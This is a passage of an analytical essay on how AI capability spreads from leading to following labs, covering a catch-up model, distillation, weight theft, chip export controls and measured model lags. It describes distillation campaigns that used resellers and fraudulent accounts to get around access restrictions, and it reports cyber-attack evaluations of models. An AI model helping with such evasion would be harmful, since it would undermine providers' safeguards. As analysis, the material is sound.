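| Both research speeds rise tenfold, δ is unchanged | 60 units | 6 months | 12 months |
| Both research speeds and δ rise tenfold | 6 units | 18 days | 5 weeks |
| Only the leader's research speed rises tenfold | 74 units | 7 months | 29 months |

δ determines whether the gap grows tenfold or not at all, so the model reduces the disagreement about leaks and espionage in Kokotajlo's argument to the value of one parameter. In terms of the two branches, Premises 1 and 5 depend on whether δ keeps up with ν − a.

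In the fourth row, a software intelligence explosion has started in the leading project but not yet in its rival. The gap is 74 units, only moderately larger than the 60 in the second row. The follower's own research was slow to begin with, so speeding it up tenfold helps much less than speeding up diffusion would.

These resting gaps take time to develop. With a δ of 13 percent, the gap moves half the remaining distance to its resting level about every five months. Six months after the acceleration in the second row, it would be about 36 units, compared with 60 eventually. A short takeoff could therefore end before the gap has fully opened.

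In Gan's accelerating calibration, the leader's speed rises about 28-fold over the 18 months while δ stays at 10.6 percent. By the end, the resting gap is roughly three times the length of the whole capability index, far larger than the gap that can open during the takeoff. Running his equations forward gives an actual gap of about 0.64 on the index when the leader finishes, up from 0.06 at the start. The lag shrinks slightly, from six months to just under five, and the catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months. Someone who looked only at the lag would think the follower was gaining, even though the gap had grown about elevenfold.

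### Can a follower overtake?

Copying alone cannot put a follower ahead. If a is zero and the leader halts, the gap keeps halving but never reaches zero. The follower needs some research of its own to catch up, and must rely on that research entirely to move ahead, because it then has nobody to copy.

Whether a moving leader loses its lead therefore depends on how ν compares with a. The follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If the leader is slower, the resting gap is negative and the follower eventually passes the leader, unless the leader finishes the takeoff first.

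In the main case the follower's own speed is about 0.2, so a leader that slowed to 0.3 of its normal pace would stay ahead. But the gap would shrink to less than one unit, and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months towards 3. A leader that slowed to 0.1 would lose its lead after about 16 months, only four months later than if it stopped. A leader that slows down can therefore stay ahead but lose most of the time it could later pause without being caught.

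When research accelerates, the leader in Gan's model stays ahead as long as it devotes at least 0.86 percent of its computing power to capability research. It normally devotes half. At 0.5 percent, the follower passes it after about 20 months. The threshold is so low because the follower, as calibrated, does so little research of its own. By the same formula, the threshold would rise to 12.5 percent if the follower's own research ran at half the leader's pace.

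A follower that overtakes the leader can also still lose the race. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower passes it during the pause. By the time the leader restarts, its stock of chips has grown 64-fold, and it finishes the takeoff less than four months later, before the follower does. The follower stopped benefiting from diffusion when it took the lead, and its own research was too slow to keep it ahead. The leader retakes the lead without copying anything from the follower, because knowledge in the model flows only from the original leader. A temporary lead would still matter if the follower could use it to do lasting damage before the leader restarted.

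### Slowing the follower down

A government that wants more time can try to slow the follower's own research, perhaps by restricting its supply of chips, or slow diffusion through better security. Gan simulates three such measures, all starting from the same gap:

| Measure | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 months |
| Cut the follower's own research speed by 25 percent | 13.5 months |
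| Halve the diffusion rate δ | 14.9 months |

The measures in the table differ in size, and Gan does not model their cost or feasibility, so the table does not show that security works better than chip controls. In the constant-speed version, equal percentage cuts to a and δ have nearly equal effects when the catch-up time is twice the lag. Cutting either by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months, and halving either adds about 4.5 months. In the simulation, halving δ adds only 2.9 months, because the follower's own research speeds up during the catch-up and makes diffusion less important.

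Timing matters more. If the government halves δ early, years before the leader halts, the gap has time to settle at its new resting level of 12 units, and the constant-speed catch-up time is 24 months. If δ falls only at the halt, the catch-up time is about 16 months. Halving the follower's own research years earlier gives about 17 months, hardly more than halving it at the halt. So if these measures were equally feasible, early security would be worth more than the simulated figures suggest.

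The extra months are useful mainly because the leader can spend them on safety research. With both countries racing at full speed, Gan's scenario has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader lowers this to 29 percent. Halving diffusion allows a longer pause, which lowers it to 18 percent. But these figures assume that all danger ends once the first country completes its takeoff. If the follower's takeoff remains dangerous, the 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 percent to 94 percent.

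### Is a constant δ realistic?

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint, and he describes its calibration as illustrative. He says he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code. A reader can check the constant-speed formulas by hand in a few minutes, so the larger doubts are about their assumptions.

The first is that diffusion closes the same share of the gap however wide the gap becomes. Economists have used this form since Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed it in 1966 to explain how poorer countries catch up with richer ones. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares it with a logistic form, in which diffusion weakens when the follower is far behind, perhaps because distant technologies are harder to adopt. The logistic form multiplies the diffusion term by the follower's level as a fraction of the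 leader's.

The two forms are almost identical for a close follower but can lead to opposite outcomes for a distant one. Suppose the leader's own innovation raises its productivity 10 percentage points a year faster than the follower's does, and the diffusion coefficient is 8 percent. Under the Nelson–Phelps form, the follower's productivity settles at about 44 percent of the leader's and then grows at the leader's rate. Under the logistic form, the follower's productivity shrinks toward zero as a share of the leader's.

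Benhabib and Spiegel estimated both forms on the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the logistic one fit better. They identified 27 countries with too little schooling to keep up with the United States, and 22 of them fell further behind. National productivity over 35 years is a loose analogy for AI laboratories over 18 months, and a laboratory is unlikely to fall behind for lack of basic schooling. But it could lack the chips to run the leader's methods, which is close to Bostrom's worry about the cyclist who loses shelter from the wind. In that case, a constant δ is most misleading late in the takeoff, when the gap is widest, and the follower would end up even further behind than Gan's equations imply.

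There is some direct evidence that AI developers make more progress where they trail. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied ratings from LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Among 12 developers, a gap to the best rival that was 10 points larger before a release was associated with 4.8 points more improvement from that release. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12. This figure is per release rather than per month, so it can't confirm Gan's 10.6 percent.

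This may not be diffusion, though. When Raman and colleagues separated a developer's own weakness in a category from the strength of its rivals, improvement appeared to be related to the weakness rather than to the rivals' strength. Their theoretical model produces the same pattern without any copying, because a developer that is weak in mathematics, for example, still has the easy improvements left to make there. To the extent that this explains catching up, better security at the leading laboratory would slow followers less than Gan's simulations suggest, and followers would depend less on the leader's progress.

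A single index of capability is a further simplification. Raman and colleagues found that 29 of 104 developer-skill pairs showed the same relative strength or weakness in every quarter, so a developer that trails overall may well lead in a particular field. Whether the gap is growing or shrinking can also depend on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that on a metric with an upper bound, the leader approaches the bound first and slows down, so cheaper models eventually close most of the gap. A model that answers 98 percent of questions correctly looks nearly equal to one that answers 99 percent, but it makes twice as many mistakes, which could be decisive in a task that needs hundreds of correct steps in a row.

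## How does AI capability spread, and can a leader stop it?

In Gan's model, a single number, δ, represents everything a follower learns from the leader. In practice, capability spreads through several channels at once, each passing on different things. A published paper explains a method but doesn't include a trained model, while a thief can run a stolen model immediately without understanding how it was made. A leader that blocks one channel may only push its rivals towards another.

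### Papers, people and announcements

AI capability used to spread mainly through publication. Once a paper describes a method, a follower needs only engineers who can reproduce it and enough chips to use it. A leader can close this channel by publishing less, and the leading developers have largely done so. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) observe in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that new algorithms now spread mainly when employees switch companies, along with some leaks and parallel discoveries.

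A researcher who changes employers takes along knowledge that papers tend to leave out, such as which experiments failed. The new employer still needs chips and data to use this knowledge, which starts to go out of date as soon as the researcher leaves. Companies can delay such moves by contract where the law allows it, and governments can restrict emigration. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026), drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, describes the main precedent, Britain's failed attempt to keep its industrial technology at home, which included restrictions on the emigration of skilled steam engineers. Kokotajlo replies that one AI project leaks far less than a whole economy. This is plausible for a project with a few hundred people in a guarded building, but less so for companies that employ thousands and recruit from one another.

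Sometimes a follower only needs to know that something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and published a graph showing that its results improved with more computing power per answer. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce, presumably because other laboratories then knew where to look. Suppose ten research directions seem equally promising, only one works, and each takes a month to test. A laboratory without a hint needs five and a half months on average to find the right one, while a laboratory that already knows which one works needs one month.

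The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's announcement. According to Forethought's post, DeepSeek copied and improved on training techniques from American companies. OpenAI complained the same month that DeepSeek had also trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek had OpenAI's graph, years of published research, capable engineers and, if the complaint is right, those outputs. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. The case is therefore good evidence that a well-staffed follower can respond within months, but it is little help in deciding which channel a leader should close.

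A leader could keep its results secret, but a company has to tell customers and investors what its models can do. Secrecy also doesn't stop a follower from rediscovering the results independently. In Gan's equation, rediscovery is part of the follower's own research, a, rather than δ, because nothing passes from the leader. Rediscovery can take years, as it did with public-key cryptography, and a leader can delay it only by slowing the follower's research, for instance by restricting its access to chips.

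### Falling costs help the leader too

Rediscovering a capability gets cheaper every year. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Followers do not necessarily catch up as costs fall, as Pilz and colleagues explain.

They describe a model's performance as the result of two conversions. Hardware turns money into computing operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance:

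performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is the price performance of hardware and f_a is the efficiency of algorithms. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less money, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance, so the developer with the largest budget is usually the first to reach each new capability.

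The rates they cite allow a rough estimate of the resulting lags. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing power needed for image recognition every nine months. Together these halve the cost of a given performance about every six and a half months. If everyone has access to the same improvements and budgets stay constant, a smaller developer has to wait this long to reach the leader's present level:

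| Training budget | Wait at these rates | Wait if efficiency improves ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's | 22 months | 2.2 months |
| A hundredth | 43 months | 4.3 months |
| A thousandth | 65 months | 6.5 months |

By the time a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches the leader's current capability, the leader has advanced to a level that the smaller developer would need ten times its budget to match. As in Kokotajlo's correction, faster shared progress shortens the lag but doesn't reduce this advantage.

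Followers take longer to reach the leader's current level if the leader keeps its new algorithms to itself. A developer with a tenth of the budget would need more than six years instead of 22 months if it benefited only from cheaper hardware and found no better algorithms of its own. Growing budgets also favour the leader. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. Such growth doesn't change when a follower reaches today's level, but the leader will be further ahead by then.

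Followers catch up fully where performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more has improved them little since. Where only relative performance counts, a small lead can matter a lot. Pilz and colleagues cite automated trading, where a slightly faster program can take most of the profit. Some kinds of military competition may be similar, so a follower that reaches a useful level of AI cannot assume it is safe from a rival with slightly better AI.

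### Open models and distillation

In Pilz and colleagues' basic model, developers can use only what they train themselves. In practice, a follower can avoid most of the training cost if someone else publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. Meta did this with Llama 2 in July 2023. Others can then have the whole trained model as soon as they download it. They still need chips to run it and skill to modify it, and they don't necessarily learn how to train its successor. The developer can prevent this spread only before publication, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

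The leader doesn't have to publish its best weights, but it usually sells access to its best public model, which makes distillation possible. A follower sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave an unusually detailed account of three such campaigns against its model Claude. Anthropic attributed them to three Chinese laboratories, partly on the basis of account data and shared infrastructure:

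| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

The laboratories obtained more than finished answers. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a given response, which makes better training material than the response alone. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so the grades could serve as the reward signal for training another model.

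This channel can be fast. According to the same account, when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Collecting the answers and training on them takes longer, but the follower does not have to wait for a paper or a departing employee.

Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the follower still needs chips and a reasonably good model of its own to train. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which includes an example of the work involved. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of its answers, translating them with another OpenAI model and training a model from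 the Chinese company Alibaba on the resulting 10,750 examples. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

American officials have treated distillation as a national security problem since the spring of 2026. A White House memo of 23 April accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, three American security agencies published an advisory that listed the models each of six Chinese companies had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. As quoted in ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, the agencies claimed that distillation had let the companies develop their models much faster and more cheaply, "likely with Chinese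 government awareness". According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), China's commerce ministry replied that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and threatened to retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

The two sides disagree most about how much of Chinese laboratories' progress distillation explains. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have reasons to exaggerate, and so does Anthropic, which competes with these laboratories and has long supported restrictions on their chips. The number of exchanges doesn't settle the question either. DeepSeek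 accounts for less than 1 percent of the exchanges Anthropic reported, but a few thousand well-chosen answers were enough to be useful in Shanghai. Measuring how quickly the same laboratories improve after a leader cuts them off would be more informative. If Gan's calibration is right and diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress, they should slow down sharply.

Cutting off China's laboratories is difficult. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the laboratories bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' questions with those of ordinary customers. A single question about data analysis looks harmless until hundreds of accounts send thousands of variations. Anthropic now looks for such patterns, checks some kinds of customer more carefully and shares what it finds with other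 companies. It is also trying to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. This may be hard because a clear, complete explanation is useful for training as well as to customers. A writer for Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan would worry China's laboratories. The US Treasury has threatened sanctions, which might be a stronger deterrent because they could affect the rest of a company's business.

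### Stolen weights

A follower that steals a leader's model gets all of its abilities, including those the leader does not sell. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that AI companies cannot currently stop a state from stealing their models. It cites a framework with five levels of security, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and the paper argues that no quick fix could raise them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. It concludes that a huge lead is unlikely because a competitor could always steal the latest model.

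In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, a single theft closes the gap only temporarily. If a follower that normally trails by 6 units steals the leader's newest AI model and catches up completely, the gap grows back to 3 units in about five months and to almost 5 in a year. This happens because the leader continues at 1 unit a month, while the follower's own research still proceeds at a fifth of that speed. To stay level, the follower has to keep stealing, and each theft gives the leader another chance to notice. The follower also needs enough chips to run the stolen model and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge, people who can use and improve it.

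A temporary tie could still be very valuable if it came at the right moment, such as just before the leader expected to gain a decisive advantage. A leader that wants to rule this out has to start improving its security early, because the work takes much longer than a late takeoff may allow.

### What do chip controls slow?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls mainly slow the follower's own research, but they also affect copying, since distilling a model and running a stolen one both require computing power.

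Despite the controls, Chinese companies legally rented American chips in foreign data centres, and smugglers brought other chips into China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that such remote access provided nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, estimates that the share from overseas data centres was roughly 30 percent.

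On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting remote access to US AI chips abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, counting linked data centres together. The department considers diversion especially likely from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so exports of advanced chips to these countries also require licences, with an exception for some American companies.

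The rule's threshold is low enough to obstruct frontier training, but it obstructs small-scale imitation less. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, and training the 2023 model GPT-4 took more than that. The same chips could quickly finish a much smaller job, such as training an existing model on a few thousand distilled answers.

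Early signs suggest that the rule is hurting AI developers. Tencent's president said that reduced access could make a future model take longer to develop, and The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. These are forecasts and reactions from the first weeks, and nobody has yet measured slower progress in the models themselves. Large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance appear to hold big stocks of Nvidia chips. Smaller laboratories, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, have less in reserve and need new models to attract investors.

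Gan's model allows a rough estimate of how much losing chips would delay China. Research in the model rises with the square root of computing power. If China lost all its rented and smuggled chips, nearly 45 percent of its supply by the Institute for Progress's figures, its own research would therefore slow by about a quarter. In Gan's simulation, a cut of that size lengthened the catch-up time by only a month and a half, to 13.5 months. If the shortage also slowed copying by a quarter, the constant-speed formula would give 16 months. China would probably lose less computing power than this, at least at first, because companies have stockpiles and, as one consultant suggested, middlemen may find capacity in places like Japan or Kazakhstan.

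Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because a laboratory needs advanced chips to distil on a large scale. The Reuters review supports the opposite worry, that distillation lets a laboratory get more from the chips it has. A former Alibaba engineer said the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query many times. Both can be true, since controls limit how much a follower can distil, but whatever distillation it still manages reduces the harm the controls do to it.

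The usual objection to controls is that they push China to build its own chips, and there is some evidence for this. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* expects the November rule to accelerate the use of domestic chips. But part of that shift was already under way. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two Chinese chipmakers were expected to gain market share as Beijing pushed for self-reliance. China has also, in effect, blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which Washington allows it to buy, to create demand for domestic products. Beijing would therefore probably want its own chip industry even without the latest rule, although earlier controls may have helped persuade it.

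China's self-reliance in chips will take time. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun to produce a generation of AI memory that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, and only a fifth of its output is usable. The value of export controls therefore depends on when takeoff happens. If it comes within two or three years, the controls may hold back China's research when a lead matters most, and domestic chips will arrive too late to compensate. If it comes in ten years, China may by then have a chip industry that the United States cannot restrict, partly because of the controls.

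### Keeping the best model private

A leader can slow distillation further by restricting who may use its newest models, or by using them only internally. Anthropic's ban on commercial use in China is a mild restriction, and resellers got around it. Offering a model only to a short list of vetted customers would be harder to evade, since a company can watch fifty customers more closely than millions. If the leader keeps a model internal, outsiders can't query it to distill it, and they might not even know that its capabilities are possible. The technology could still spread through theft or departing staff.

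MiniMax's quick switch suggests that distillers start copying a model when it becomes public. If a follower trails the leader's public models by six months, and the leader uses each new model privately for three months before releasing it, the follower is nine months behind, though comparisons of public models would show only six.

The same delay matters more as research accelerates. If inputs to AI grow tenfold a year, as assumed earlier, they grow by a factor of about 1.8 during a three-month delay. At ten times that pace, they grow by a factor of about 316. A company that automates its own research could therefore build up a large gap between its internal and public systems without changing its release policy. It would also have a new reason to hold models back, because they would be more valuable doing research for the company than being sold as products.

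A company that withholds its best model on its own loses sales, and the follower can still distil the best model that a domestic competitor sells. If that competitor is two months behind, withholding the model delays the follower by about two months. A government could require all its companies to hold back, but Forethought expects that blocking diffusion in this way would take a large, well-coordinated effort. American companies would be competing fiercely to sell AI services abroad, and every blocked sale would make the country poorer in the short run. Forethought thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies might still make the effort against authoritarian countries, as it already has to some extent with chips.

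Rivals also learn less about a leader that hides its models. They may underestimate its lead if they judge by public models alone, or overestimate its lead if they suspect that it is hiding something, and an overestimate could be enough to start a race.

### Would automated research speed up copying?

Nobody has measured whether diffusion, Gan's δ, would accelerate along with research, so the best available approach is to ask what limits each channel.

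Automation should make imitation faster. Chinese companies have already written software to automate distillation, and AI agents could choose the questions, check the answers and run the training with little human help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI can provide some of the expertise needed to steal a model or run a stolen one. A follower with its own automated researchers could also test a rumoured idea within days, so it would get a usable result sooner after an announcement like o1's.

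Commercial incentives also encourage AI capability to spread. In a scenario from Forethought's post, American AI systems teach workers in German factories to build new kinds of robots, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. The robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them would then be abroad from the start, and a rival could buy a robot and take it apart.

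Diffusion may slow if AI systems do most of the research, because they do not change employers or talk to friends at other companies. Only a small human staff would need to know the important secrets, and the leader could publish nothing and sell nothing it considers sensitive. It might also instruct the systems it sells not to help foreign companies copy its technology. Forethought raises this possibility in a post but does not say how well it would work. Human employees who leave would also take less useful knowledge with them, because it would go out of date faster. If research runs ten times faster, a departing employee's knowledge is as outdated after one month as it would otherwise have been after ten.

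These arguments apply to different channels, so neither is enough to answer the question alone. Hiring would probably not speed up much, because it depends on how quickly people change jobs. Distillation could speed up a great deal, but only while the leader keeps selling its newest models, so much depends on whether the leader needs the revenue. An automated laboratory might need outside support for a year or two, which is easier to imagine than the five years Kokotajlo assumed.

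Theft is the hardest channel to judge, because automation would make it both less frequent and more harmful. In a human laboratory, the knowledge is spread over hundreds of people, and a spy can obtain only part of it. In an automated one, much of it is in the weights of the systems that do the research, so a thief who copies the weights gets those systems as well as the knowledge. Diffusion would then alternate between long periods in which almost nothing leaked and sudden jumps, whereas Gan's δ represents it as closing a steady share of the gap each month.

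After such a jump, the follower's progress would depend on its chips. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could do research at about a third of the leader's pace, so it would fall behind again, though more slowly than before the theft.

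## How far behind are the followers today, and how fast is the frontier moving?

Nobody can observe δ directly, but evaluators can test a follower's model and find when the leader's models first did as well. They use this method to track how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed ones, and how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. In most tests from 2026, both lags were between four and eight months.

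Network defenders need the open lag to judge how soon a small state or a criminal gang could run a capability on its own machines. For a race between states, the national lag matters more. The two lags are close at present because most leading Chinese developers publish their best models. If those developers stopped publishing, the open lag would grow and the national lag would stay the same.

### From a lag to a gap

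Open models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time between those two dates.

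This test sets a low bar for the follower. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of them. If the open model's actual score has to be higher, the lag is six months.

The average capability gap in the same data is 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take almost seven months, and converting the four-month lag into points gives a gap of less than 5, which is much too small. The stricter test removes most of the discrepancy, because its six-month lag converts to 7 points.

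Models also improve in jumps, so a follower rarely has an exact match among the leader's earlier models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the lag. An evaluator can match the follower with the next frontier model above it, which makes the lag look too short, or with the next one below, which makes it look too long. The third, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit smooth trend lines and compare those.

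The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 at 150 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. When K2.6 came out, GPT-5 was more than eight months old and Gemini 3 Pro was five months old. Interpolating linearly between their scores and release dates gives a lag of about seven months.

### China and the United States

Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that open models trailed by an average of only three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The open lag was probably shorter partly because American companies such as Meta released strong open models in those years.

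Later estimates are similar. In the spring of 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two benchmarks that developers could not have trained on. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article forecasts that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts chips and distillation.

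Some widely read reports, however, suggest that China has nearly caught up with the United States. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a similar finding from Bloomberg Intelligence. DeepSeek's new model scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best. The gap was about 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year.

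These percentages depend heavily on how hard the test is. In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on an index from Artificial Analysis and the best American model scored 65, a gap of 28 percent. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, and Anthropic had released a new model, but neither change is likely to explain most of a ninefold difference between the percentages. On an easy test, good models all score near the top, however much their abilities differ. A time lag is easier to interpret because it compares the follower with models whose release dates are known.

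### One model with many lags

Even so, a model's lag depends on who tests it and what they test it on. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is the best example because so many evaluators tested it.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested an open-weight model's hacking skills. The model attempted 70 short tasks, five times each, and then a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers mathematics, science and programming as well as hacking. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses public scores from Artificial Analysis.

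| Evaluator and test | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own account, programming | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | at most 2 months |
| yaroslavvb, public index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

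AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Some models may lag by more than seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier.

Lags appear to be longer on long tasks than on short ones. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or long-range planning. If the pattern is real, it matters for a takeoff, since research is more like a 20-hour task than an exam question. Lags also differ between other skills. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

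Moonshot's Kimi K3 had even more uneven results. When it came out in July 2026, it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the evaluator Arena's comparison of web-page coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that in the same simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The assessment also tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choice, for about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

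The hacking results showed a wide American lead, and they were more relevant for military purposes than the coding results. A government that followed the coding results would have thought the lead was gone. Still, a follower can be dangerous even when it is far behind, since Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack without human help in one of ten attempts.

### Why the scores can mislead

Published scores probably understate the gap on balance. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, and Epoch notes evidence that open models do relatively worse on private ones. CAISI's programming results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent on a public benchmark, but they scored 42 and 78 percent on a private one that CAISI wrote.

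Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes tuning models to benchmarks as standard practice across the industry, not just in Chinese labs, with many companies buying training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. If everyone inflates their scores equally, the gap doesn't change. But the article also suggests that GLM-5.3 is a narrower model than its American competitors. If so, benchmarks overstate its abilities more than theirs.

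Another reason is that evaluators can include only models they have access to, so the scores miss any lead a company has in systems it uses only internally.

The scores also leave out how many copies of a model each side can run. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If both had identical models, the United States could run about 16 times as many copies working as researchers or hackers.

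Other errors make the followers look further behind than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Small details of the setup can matter a lot. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics when CAISI did not use the prompt Z.ai supplied. CAISI also tested the American models with some safeguards switched off. That is the right comparison if a government can use those versions, but it overstates the advantage that ordinary American customers have.

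### What does it cost to catch up?

A follower with a small budget has to wait until a capability becomes cheap enough to reproduce. How quickly this happens is surprisingly hard to say, even with good data. Epoch's tables list estimates of the computing power used to train some models, so we can compare a leading model with a later one that scored at least as well:

| Earlier model | Later model | Time between them | Reduction in training compute | Implied reduction per year |
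|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | 21 months | 6 times | 3 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | 6 months | 8 times | about 60 times |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 7 months | 86 times | about 3,000 times |

The first two rows have the same follower, but the rates differ twentyfold. The lower rate is misleading because DeepSeek-V3 was well above GPT-4's level, so somebody could have matched GPT-4 earlier or with less computing power. The third row's rate is too high to be a trend. xAI appears to have used far more computing power for Grok 4 than competitors needed for similar results, so most of the reduction came from avoiding an inefficient approach. Epoch labels its estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 speculative.

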